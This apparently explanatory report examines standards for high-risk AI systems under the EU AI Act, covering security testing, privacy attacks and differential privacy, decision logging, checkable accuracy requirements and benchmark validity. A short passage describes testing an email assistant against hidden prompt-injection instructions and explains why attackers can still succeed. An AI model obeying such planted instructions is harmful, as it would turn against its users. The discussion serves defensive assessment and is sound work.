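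The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), was published on 14 October 2026 and gives guidance on detecting and mitigating attacks. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, with about a page of advice on each. It criticises the standard for largely omitting accidents and insiders, and for covering threats to the system's owner more than threats to users or third parties. The standard is still a good source for a provider's list of attacks to test.

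JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research centre, notes that under EU law a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. ETSI's standard contains requirements, but it doesn't provide that presumption either. By October 2026 the only harmonised standard published for the AI Act was the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date.

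No future edition of these documents will be able to certify that every attack fails. Suppose testers try 1,000 hidden instructions on an email assistant and none of them works. With 95% confidence, the success rate for instructions of that kind is below about 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts of their own has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.95

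Even this calculation understates the risk, because it assumes that attackers use the same kinds of instruction as the testers. A real attacker studies the system, drops what fails and builds on what nearly worked. Stability proofs of the kind in ISO/IEC 24029 don't solve this problem, because attackers can make changes larger than the proof covers and invent new attacks after the system is certified. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in the introduction to prEN 18282 that protection against all possible attacks can't be guaranteed.

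A standard can require that particular controls exist and that particular attacks fail at a stated rate. A security claim is useful if it specifies the attacks, what the attacker knew and how many attempts they had. A claim such as "secure against prompt injection" omits these details and is probably false.

### Privacy

A model can reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on. A language model trained on a company's email may memorise a phone number and reproduce it when a user types the words that came before it in the email. This is more likely if the number appeared many times in the training data.

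Leaks can also be indirect. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, so someone who already has a person's record can often estimate whether the model was trained on it. This attack is called membership inference. If the training data come from an addiction clinic, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to infer sensitive information about the training data. Deleting names from the data doesn't prevent either attack.

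The main international document on privacy in AI systems will be ISO/IEC 27091, *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection*, which reached the final-draft stage in July 2026. It offers guidance on finding privacy risks throughout a system's life, evaluating their consequences and treating them. The risks go beyond leaks from training data. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, an AI system can also link information from separate sources to one person, or infer sensitive details that the person never disclosed.

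A provider can test for leaks by planting invented secrets in the training data, such as a made-up card number, and then trying to get the model to reproduce them. Even if the model reproduces none of them, a better attack might still work, as in security. But privacy can have a guarantee, mostly unavailable in security, that holds against every attack on the trained model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

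That guarantee is **differential privacy**. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a training procedure that makes some random choices. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. (This ε is unrelated to the distance ε in robustness proofs.) Because this limit applies in both directions, nobody who studies the trained model can become much surer that a particular person's data were used to train it.

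When ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If training without Ana's medical record would have a 1% chance of producing a model that completes "Ana has" with her actual diagnosis, training with her record has at most a 2.7% chance. Similarly, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that Ana's record was in the data can become at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, sure of it, however much they study the model.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the 1% chance could rise only to 1.1%. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula no longer rules out anything in Ana's case. The model might still be private in practice, but the guarantee wouldn't show it. An advertisement that mentions differential privacy without giving ε is therefore close to meaningless.

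The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is to limit how much any one example can change the model at each step, then add random noise to hide the example's remaining influence. The developer tracks the total privacy lost over all the steps. This method generally gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small number δ added to the right-hand side of the formula to allow for rare failures. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for small groups, because a pattern that appears in only a few records is hard to distinguish from one person's data.

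There is a good deal that differential privacy does not cover:

- It doesn't hide facts about the population. If a model learns from medical records that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer can use this against a smoker whose record was never in the data.
- It doesn't protect information about Ana that is in other people's records. If a dozen colleagues mention her illness in their emails, removing her own emails changes little.
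- It applies to what the training procedure releases. A thief who copies the raw data, or reads what users type into the finished system, gets around it entirely.
- It depends on the unit. If the guarantee covers single records and Ana has ten of them, then ε = 1 for each record allows a total of ε = 10 for Ana.

The guarantee also fails if the code that adds the noise contains a mistake. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-226, is for organisations that have to judge such claims. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and describes common "privacy hazards", the pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software.

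To show why its guidelines are needed, NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy doesn't support that promise, because it limits what an attacker can learn without reducing it to zero. NIST also regards the lack of standards as an obstacle to using the technique well. A standard could require the provider to declare ε, δ, the unit and the stages of training covered, and to have someone check the code. The stages matter because a model fine-tuned privately on hospital records has no guarantee for the web pages that trained it earlier. With this information, an assessor could verify a mathematical claim, which is rare for a learned system.

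### Traceability

When a person disputes a decision, someone has to find out what the system did and why. The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1 sets a fairly demanding traceability requirement for European high-risk systems. The automatic logs must contain enough information for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

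To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know when it happened, the system's input and output, the model version, which outside data the system used and what any human did with the result. The JRC suggests that standards could define a minimum set of generally applicable items to log, including timestamps, versions, user actions and decisions. Bisconti and Galisai would add the system's confidence and any tools it used. They also want synchronised clocks and a way to detect tampering, since the company under investigation usually keeps the log.

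Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical specification for logs and prEN 18229-1 adapts that specification to the AI Act. Neither document was final in June 2026.

The draft of the international document, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), describes events that can trigger a log entry. These can come from operation (such as a software error or a user's request), automated monitoring (such as an input unlike those the system was built for) or human oversight. The provider chooses which events to log based on risk and "shall" justify the criteria in its technical documentation. Oddly, the draft only recommends that entries have a timestamp, though a timestamp "shall" be as accurate as the type of event requires.

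prEN 18229-1 requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The provider sets the level of traceability by looking at the hazardous situations it has identified in its risk management. If one of them could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and work out its cause. That could take years, and a default setting that deletes logs after 30 days would not comply.

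Keeping logs for a long time reduces privacy. A log of inputs and outputs is a new collection of personal data, which differentially private training does not protect. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 states that organisations "shall" identify the privacy and security requirements for their logs, and it describes removing identities as one option. A log without identities can still be used to measure error rates, but it can't help a person who disputes a particular decision. A provider can preserve most of the privacy and most of the ability to trace individual decisions by replacing names with case numbers and storing the key separately, under stricter access controls.

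### Where the data came from

A decision log covers one moment of use. The model's behaviour also depends on data collected months or years earlier, so traceability has to include data provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people did to them afterwards.

ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses them. The record "should" include at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. The date matters if somebody reports an attack. Suppose criminals took over an abandoned website and served poisoned pages from it between 3 and 9 March. A developer can use the address to check whether the site is in the training data, and the date to check whether the copy is from that week. If it isn't, the developer may not need to retrain the model.

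Provenance doesn't show whether data are good. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which Portail Qualité lists as published, covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures for characteristics such as completeness, representativeness and how current the data are, and Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality. The evidence would take the same form as for the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, with results for each dataset. A European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, was still in development in July 2026.

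### The log of a disputed decision

Imagine that a lender uses a learned system to estimate whether applicants will repay. It refuses a loan in March, and in May the applicant complains that the refusal counted a debt she had repaid in January. The lender finds this log:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:07:22 UTC |
| Case | 58213 |
| Input | Income €2,900 a month; one outstanding debt of €8,000 |
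| Data source | Credit bureau file dated 31 December 2025 |
| Model version | 4.2, with the hash of the model file |
| Setting | Refuse if the estimated risk of default is above 0.20 |
| Output | 0.23; refusal recommended |
| Human action | Loan officer 17 confirmed the refusal at 14:07:31 |

The investigator loads version 4.2, enters the same input and gets 0.23 again, so the log appears to be sound. Then she removes the debt and gets 0.14, which is below the threshold. The out-of-date credit file caused the refusal, and the lender should reverse it. The log also shows that the loan officer confirmed the refusal nine seconds after the system recommended it, which is hardly enough time to read the application, let alone question the recommendation.

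Now suppose the log has no model version. The lender was replacing version 4.1 with 4.2 that week, and both were running on 3 March. Both give 0.23 on the original input, so the investigator can't tell from the output which one made the decision. Without the debt, version 4.2 gives 0.14 but version 4.1 gives 0.21, which is still a refusal. The lender can't tell whether the wrong debt changed the outcome, although every other item in the log is correct.

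Without a record of the version, the lender also cannot show that the model in use was the one it had tested, so the accuracy figure in its documentation may describe a different system. If version 4.1 turns out to have a fault, the lender cannot tell which other applicants that week were affected and would have to review them all.

A version number that covers only the model is also not enough. Somebody may have lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20 the day before or, in a system built on a language model, reworded the standing instructions. ETSI recommends an audit log of such changes but doesn't require one. The lender has to keep the old model files too, because an investigator can do little with the entry "4.2" if somebody has deleted that version.

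## Writing a requirement that can be checked

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but two assessors could apply this phrase to the same test results and reach opposite conclusions without misreading the Act. Suppose a system that flags urgent chest X-rays is tested on 1,000 films. It flags 30 of the 50 urgent films and 19 of the other 950. One assessor passes the system because it classified 96.1% of the films correctly, while the other fails it because it missed 20 of the 50 urgent films.

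A requirement is checkable if two competent assessors, working independently with the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which ordered the standards for the AI Act, calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where they apply. It defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and distinguishes this from the share of correct answers. But under the decision, the standards should also make providers select and declare their own metrics and levels.

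*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices needed to judge a system against the Act's phrase: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. A provider that makes all four choices has a lot of room to make its product look appropriate.

### A requirement for the invented X-ray system

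The table builds a requirement for the invented system one step at a time. The pass mark is the value a measured property must reach, and the rule for deciding whether it has.

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The system moves chest X-rays that probably show an urgent finding to the top of the radiologist's reading list. A radiologist still reads every film. |
| Population | Patients aged 18 or over whom an emergency department sends for a chest X-ray. |
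| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity, counted by patient. A case is urgent if at least two of three radiologists, reading independently, see a collapsed lung, free air under the diaphragm, or fluid filling more than half of one side of the chest. |
| Operating conditions | Films from fixed and portable machines, at the alert threshold set in the product on sale. A case with no flag within two minutes counts as not flagged. |
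| Subgroups | Women; men; ages 18 to 64; ages 65 and over; fixed machines; portable machines. |
| Pass mark | Sensitivity shall be at least 90% and specificity at least 85% overall. Sensitivity shall be at least 85% in every subgroup. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval shall reach each figure. |
| Evidence | A report giving the version tested, the source of the films, every exclusion with its reason, and the counts behind each percentage. |

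The intended purpose comes first because it determines how much harm an error does. In this example, missing a collapsed lung delays its discovery. If a hospital used the same system to decide which films nobody needed to read, a collapsed lung it missed might never be found. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management follows the AI Act in counting promotional and sales materials, as well as the manual, as part of the intended purpose. A brochure promising to "rule out" a collapsed lung would therefore call for a stricter requirement, even if the manual didn't make that claim.

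The measure counts the two kinds of error separately. A provider could combine them into one score by deciding, say, that a missed urgent case is as bad as 20 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weighting assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. A combined score also makes it hard for an outsider to see what weight the provider chose. With separate figures, somebody still has to make a judgement when setting the two pass marks, but outsiders can see it.

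Without the two-minute rule, a system could reject difficult films, and the provider could leave them out of the results. Counting by patient closes a smaller loophole, in which ten films of one obvious case would count as ten successes.

The subgroup requirements go further than the law. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, quotes the AI Act's requirement that providers document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used, but the Act sets no minimum for any group. Portable machines are on the invented list because hospitals use them for patients who are too ill to stand and most likely to need a quick reading. The list doesn't cover combinations, such as older women X-rayed on portable machines. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of each characteristic and still represent combinations of them badly. A committee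 could add combinations to the list, but the test set would need enough urgent cases for each one.

The specificity figure is based on the radiologist's workload. Suppose 100 films are waiting at the start of a shift, five of them are urgent, and each takes three minutes to read. A system that just meets the pass marks flags about 19 films, which take about 56 minutes to read. If the emergency doctors want the radiologist to finish the flagged films within an hour, specificity can't be much lower. At 80%, the flagged films would take about 70 minutes.

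The sensitivity figure is harder to derive. Without the system, an urgent film waits about 150 minutes on average. With it, a flagged film waits about 28 minutes, but an urgent film that the system misses waits about 178, because 19 other films have moved ahead of it. A system that found only half of the urgent films would still cut their average wait to about 100 minutes. An improvement in the average would therefore justify quite a poor system, so somebody has to decide how many patients may wait longer so that others wait less. In the invented case, a committee of radiologists, emergency doctors and patients decided that one urgent patient in ten may wait longer.

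Comparing the system with people doesn't remove that decision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average human or the best one. They use the example of melanoma-detection software to show that the answer depends on how the software is used. If it replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients, it has to outperform the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower level of performance may be enough.

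A published standard would split the contents of the table into separate clauses. The first principle of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to drafting documents that assessors can use, is to separate requirements for the object from methods for a particular activity, such as testing, and from rules for the assessment as a whole. The invented standard would therefore put the pass marks in one clause and the method of labelling films in another, so a committee could revise the method without reopening debate about the marks. The guide's second principle is neutrality about who does the assessing. The invented requirement doesn't specify who runs the test, so the provider's own staff would have to apply the same pass mark as an outside laboratory.

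### Process or outcome

The pass marks for the invented system are outcome requirements, because they concern what the system does. A process requirement concerns what the provider does. An example is "The provider shall select a level of sensitivity suited to the clinical risk, test the system against it, and record the reasons." The Commission's request allows for both types. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", and its annex permits specifications based on processes or methodology.

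A committee can write process requirements before anyone knows what numerical threshold to set, and one set can cover thousands of different products. Process requirements can also deal with failures too rare for any affordable test to detect, which is why functional safety standards prescribe development techniques. But a provider can carry out every step and still sell a system that misses 40% of urgent films.

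An outcome requirement rules that system out, as long as the test resembles the real work. It also lets the provider build the product in any way that passes, which should help small companies with unusual methods. But it covers only what somebody thought to measure, and a provider working towards the required figure may neglect everything else.

A committee should probably write an outcome requirement wherever it can measure the property and has the authority to set the figure, then add process requirements for what remains. The invented standard could require the provider to investigate every urgent case that the system missed in the test and record the likely cause. If eight out of ten misses came from one model of X-ray machine, hospitals that own that machine would want to know, and a required percentage alone would not reveal the pattern.

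### Who sets the number

A standard can set one threshold for all providers or require each provider to choose and justify its own. A single threshold is easy to check and lets buyers compare products. It can also be wrong for an unusual hospital, go out of date as systems improve, and give providers little reason to do better than the minimum. A threshold the provider chooses can take account of local conditions, but the assessor has to judge the provider's argument for it while knowing far less about the product. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether that argument is good enough.

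The standard can narrow that disagreement by requiring the provider to set its number before seeing any test results, compare it with current practice, and state how many people per 1,000 would be worse off. It can also set a default number and let a provider depart from it only with a written justification, much as the European draft on cybersecurity does for security measures. A default seems best for the invented X-ray system, since most emergency departments have similar queues, and the few that don't could explain why.

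This choice is tied to the choice between one horizontal standard and many sectoral ones. A horizontal standard gives everyone the same vocabulary and test methods, and it covers uses that have no committee of their own, but it can't sensibly set an acceptable error rate. A sectoral committee can, but each field then needs a separate negotiation. Standards for a type of task fall in between. One of the drafts on Portail Qualité's list, prEN 18281, concerns the evaluation of computer vision systems. These include both X-ray readers and parcel sorters, so the standard can refine the test methods but can hardly set an acceptable error rate.

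The JRC faced the same difficulty in 2024, when it described what standards for the AI Act should be like. (The brief gives its authors' views, which aren't necessarily the Commission's.) It said the standards should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international work tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. A hospital that managed only its own risk of being sued, for example, would give the least attention to patients who were unlikely to sue. The JRC also wanted standards to cover products as well as organisations, and to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", with explicit criteria for providers and assessors. It warned that a large number of abstract requirements would be highly counterproductive.

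It also called for requirements that apply across sectors as far as possible. It acknowledged that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Their main objective should instead be a general layer of requirements to ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

The demands about people and products fit together well, since a requirement about missed urgent cases concerns both. It is harder for a standard to be prescriptive and also apply to every sector, because the most useful thing it could prescribe is the number. The JRC's solution is to prescribe how the provider chooses the number. A horizontal standard could then accept one X-ray system with a sensitivity of 95% and another with 80%, if both makers documented their reasons, just as the draft on risk management could accept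 both mower makers. The assessor would mostly be examining the provider's reasoning, so the focus on the product would be weaker than the JRC intended. The standard was also supposed to explain the word "appropriate", and "demonstrably appropriate" still relies on it.

The general layer is still useful because it could exclude a provider who reported only the share of correct answers, or who chose the threshold after the test. But two assessors applying it could still disagree on whether 80% is enough.

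The Commission's request does permit specifications for particular sectors, and it asks for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain systems where justified. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that this will have much effect. They expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to concentrate on procedure, and they argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across such varied uses. They are right that a single threshold cannot work for all high-risk systems. But a shared threshold looks feasible for a single use, such as sorting adult emergency X-rays, because the harms and working conditions are similar enough across hospitals.

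### Horizontal methods with sectoral thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai propose that horizontal standards define families of tests and the form of the evidence, and leave marked places, which they call "hooks", where sectoral documents, or profiles, would supply the operating conditions and thresholds. In their example, which is close to the invented X-ray system, a profile for clinical triage would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated ranges of prevalence (how common the condition is) and require confidence estimates to stay calibrated across specified demographic groups. A profile for rail could use the same tests with different thresholds, so laboratories could reuse their tools and experience.

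For the invented system, the horizontal standard would require the provider to report sensitivity with a confidence interval on representative films, and the profile would set the 90% target. The provider would then have to prove to an assessor that it had followed the general method and reached the sector's target. Bisconti and Galisai see a danger that the sector authority and the digital technology authority will each assume the other is responsible for a particular control. They recommend cooperation and cross-training.

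Bisconti and Galisai's preference for stable measurements over identical outputs makes it much easier for two assessors to agree. Suppose one laboratory measures a sensitivity of 93.1% for the invented system and another, using different hardware, measures 92.8%, with a few films flagged in one laboratory and not in the other. The second laboratory has reproduced the result under their definition, provided that the difference is within a declared limit, but would have failed under a rule that required identical outputs. They also want providers to supply a ready-made test environment so that outsiders can repeat the work easily.

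This definition allows individual decisions to change between runs. The system might miss different patients each time while the overall percentage hardly changes. That may be tolerable for a reading list, but it's harder to accept in a system that decides on loans, where an applicant could fairly object that a second run would have approved her. A profile for lending should therefore also limit how often the decision on the same application changes.

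This division of labour works only if the sector is able to write the profile. Medicine has professional bodies and a long tradition of evaluating tests. Hiring has much less to build on, and it isn't obvious who would have the authority to decide how many good applicants a system may wrongly reject. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. The invented X-ray system could run in three hospitals for a few months without changing the order of the reading list, while staff compared its flags with the radiologists' findings. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, but they would have evidence to base it on.

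### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't fit this scheme well. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about a rash, so it has no single intended purpose to enter in the first row of the table, and the population, measure and pass mark all depend on that purpose.

European standards mostly avoid the problem. The European Commission says the standards now in development focus on high-risk systems, while providers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The JRC adds that the standards should still apply to a high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model. If a company built the invented X-ray system on such a model, the requirement in the table would apply unchanged, because the finished system has a purpose even though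 the model doesn't.

The remaining party is the model's own provider. The X-ray company can learn fairly little from tests of the bare model, because the company's instructions, added data and alert threshold will all change the model's behaviour. It is also impractical to write a profile for each of several thousand uses. It would be more practical to write requirements for particular hazards, such as helping someone to make a weapon, because a committee can specify a hazard without knowing the model's intended purpose. But these requirements would cover only the listed hazards, and not how well the model performs ordinary tasks.

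Some foreseeable uses also fall outside every sectoral profile. For example, a junior doctor may upload an X-ray to a general chatbot whose provider has never offered it for medical work. Bisconti and Galisai's scheme includes tests with varied prompts and simple tools, and a published statement of which functions the provider has tested and which interactions it hasn't. The doctor would be warned if she read the statement, but it wouldn't set a required level of accuracy for the chatbot.

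### Repairing two bad requirements

A drafter can find many faults in a requirement by trying to think of a bad system that would pass it and a good one that would fail it. A bad system could pass either of the following requirements for the invented X-ray system.

> The system shall be robust to normal variation in image quality.

No system can clearly fail this. The provider decides which variation is normal and how much loss of performance still counts as robust. A repaired version names the variation and the permitted loss:

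> The laboratory shall make three altered copies of each test film: one 20% darker, one 20% lighter and one rotated by five degrees. On each set of copies, sensitivity and specificity shall each be no more than three percentage points below their values on the original films.

The committee should choose the alterations from hospital records of faulty films, not by what is easiest to program. Even then, a system could meet the revised requirement and still fail on films blurred by a patient's movement, which the vague version at least appeared to cover. A further sentence could require the provider to add to the test any fault that affects more than 1% of films in the hospitals it supplies.

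The other requirement has the opposite problem:

> The system shall flag at least 99% of collapsed lungs with a gap of more than three centimetres on films of standing patients.

Two assessors would have no trouble agreeing on the verdict, but a pass would mean very little. Large collapses are the easiest to see, and the sickest patients are usually lying down. A system that flagged every film would score 100%. The repaired version extends the requirement to the cases that matter and limits false alarms:

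> For each urgent finding listed in this standard, the system shall flag at least 85% of the patients who have it, whether they are standing or lying down. At the same alert threshold, specificity across all patients shall be at least 85%.

This would be a useful addition to the table, because good results on fluid could otherwise mask poor results on free air under the diaphragm. But if one emergency patient in 500 has free air there, a laboratory would need films from about 50,000 patients to find 100 cases. The committee could accept films collected specifically from patients known to have the condition, or it could drop the pass mark for that finding and require the provider to publish how many cases were tested and how many the system missed.

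## Building a benchmark that measures the required property

The pass marks for the invented X-ray system are percentages, and a laboratory can only check whether the system reaches them by testing it on a particular set of films. Somebody has to collect those films and label the urgent ones. If the films are too easy or carelessly labelled, a poor system can reach 90% sensitivity, and an assessor who looks only at the percentage will pass it.

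Construct validity is how well a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. An arithmetic test that puts every sum inside a long paragraph has poor construct validity, because a child who adds well but reads slowly will fail it.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for large language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts answer 21 questions about each remaining paper. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are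 approximate, because agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

In an earlier assessment, *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues (2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. They found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce.

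The main official procedure is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks for language models, running them and reporting the results. NIST opened it for comment from January to March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July, a group of government AI institutes built on that first draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). A related NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801, from a different series, so the final version of 800-2 may also have a new number.

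Both documents are mainly for people who use existing benchmarks, and the International Network explicitly leaves out how to build one. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also asked NIST to address evaluation for certification. A committee that needs its own test therefore has to adapt advice about choosing a benchmark to building one. Most of that advice also applies to systems that aren't language models, such as the invented X-ray system. In August 2026, NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a broader testing framework that includes statistical machine learning.

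### Defining the property and the situations

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging claims about AI, first distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion can be observed fairly directly, such as how often a system flags chest X-rays that a panel of radiologists judged urgent. Understanding chest X-rays is a construct, and correct flags, however many, don't establish it without further argument. A standard should use a criterion where possible, because an assessor then has less to take on trust.

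Many builders name an ability without defining it separately from the test. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A committee can check a definition by giving it to two experts who haven't seen the test and asking each to sort 50 possible items into those that belong and those that don't. If the experts often disagree, the definition needs more work.

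A clear definition also limits what people can claim from a score. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems, which require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring school mathematics but are more doubtful about its use as a measure of logical reasoning.

For the invented X-ray system, the requirement defines "urgent" as one of three findings, so the benchmark needs films that show those findings. Films that are merely abnormal would be easier to collect, since hospital archives hold many films of old scars and healed ribs, but a system could be very good at spotting those and still miss free air under the diaphragm.

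The builder then has to decide which cases to include. The requirement covers films of adults from emergency departments, taken on fixed and portable machines. The builder may be tempted to leave out awkward ones, such as blurred films and films of patients who have pacemakers or couldn't hold still. Comparing the test films with a month of hospital records will show whether such cases are missing. If 30% of the department's films come from portable machines but only 8% of the test films do, the benchmark is easier than the department's actual work.

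Language-model benchmarks are often further from real work than this. Fewer than 10% of those in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), by the American fair-housing group NFHA and its allies, describes testing whether language models that recommended homes steered buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. NFHA found that existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect this steering, and asked for field-specific benchmarks that report results for each legally protected group.

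### Sampling the cases

A benchmark's items are a sample of the cases it could have included. At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data were easy to get, and 17.1% used random sampling. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

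For the invented benchmark, the builder could include every eligible patient in turn at several hospitals until there are 4,000. If one patient in 20 is urgent, there would be about 200 urgent cases, of which only about eight would have free air under the diaphragm. If the builder adds 92 more of these cases from hospital records to report a separate result on that finding, the overall result should exclude them. Including them would raise the finding's share of urgent cases from about 4% to about a third.

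A more serious mistake is to collect the urgent films from one place and the others from another. Suppose the urgent films come from a specialist hospital and the rest from a clinic whose machine prints a small letter in the corner. A system could score almost perfectly by detecting that letter. To check for this, the builder can black out the lungs on every film and rerun the test. A system that still separates urgent from non-urgent films must be using something other than the lungs.

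### Establishing the right answers

Ground truth is the set of answers that a benchmark treats as correct. In the invented benchmark, it is the majority verdict of the three radiologists in the requirement. The radiologists must not see the system's output before giving their verdicts, because it may sway them towards agreeing with it.

Majority voting helps less than one might expect on difficult films. If each radiologist notices a faint collapse 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two notice it is:

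0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

So the panel would mark about one faint collapse in ten as non-urgent, and a system that correctly flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm. The radiologists' errors probably aren't independent, since a collapse that one finds hard to see is usually hard for the others. A CT scan would settle many of these cases, but doctors mostly order CT scans for patients they are already worried about. A benchmark limited to those patients would leave out many ordinary patients.

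The cheap alternative is a program that extracts labels from old written reports. It may label a film urgent because the report contains "collapsed lung", when the full phrase was "collapsed lung has resolved". Suppose 10 of the 200 films labelled urgent are really harmless. A system that made no mistakes would flag only the other 190 and score 95%. A system that found 93% of the truly urgent films and had a 10% false alarm rate would score about 89% and miss the pass mark because of the wrong labels.

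Wrong answers are common in published benchmarks too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and estimated that about 6.5% of the set contained errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. These errors could make an agent look overconfident by marking its confident, correct answers wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with the known errors removed, almost every agent predicted its own failures better.

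A useful way to find errors in the answer key is to look for cases where several good systems agree on an answer that differs from the key. The radiologists should reread those films, along with a random selection of the others. If they reread only the disagreements, most corrections will favour the systems, and errors that the systems share with the key will remain.

### Scoring, trying out and documenting

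The scoring rule turns an output into a score. The invented X-ray system either flags a patient or doesn't, but the committee still has to decide whether a flag raised for the wrong reason counts as correct. Suppose the system flags a patient with a collapsed right lung because of a harmless shadow on the left. For a reading list this counts as a success, because the radiologist sees the film early. If the product also draws a box around the finding, the box needs its own score.

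Free text is harder to score. According to a trade-press summary, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft describes automated benchmarks as best for structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable, and less effective for subjective ones. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks at least partly required an exact match with the stored answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. A language model can act as judge instead, and the International Network recommends checking its marks against human marks on a representative sample.

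NFHA found that checking by hand was essential because its automated scoring had missed invented content and faulty prompts. It also warned that a provider may withdraw the model that acts as judge. If a standard relied on that model, nobody could then repeat the old measurements.

Running a deliberately silly system, such as one that always chooses the longest answer in a multiple-choice test, is an easy way to check a scoring rule. If the system scores well, either the items or the rule needs changing.

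A trial with real systems can reveal subtler faults. Suppose the invented X-ray system finds 92 of 100 collapsed lungs in the trial, and 60 of those patients already have a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. The errors turn out to be uneven:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 59 of 60 | 98% |
| Without a chest drain | 33 of 40 | 83% |
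| All | 92 of 100 | 92% |

The system may have learned to recognise the tube. It is worst at finding the patients who need it most, those whose collapse nobody has noticed yet. The committee would have to revise its definition to exclude collapses that doctors are already treating. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of error analysis to check whether failures depend on the property of interest or on something else.

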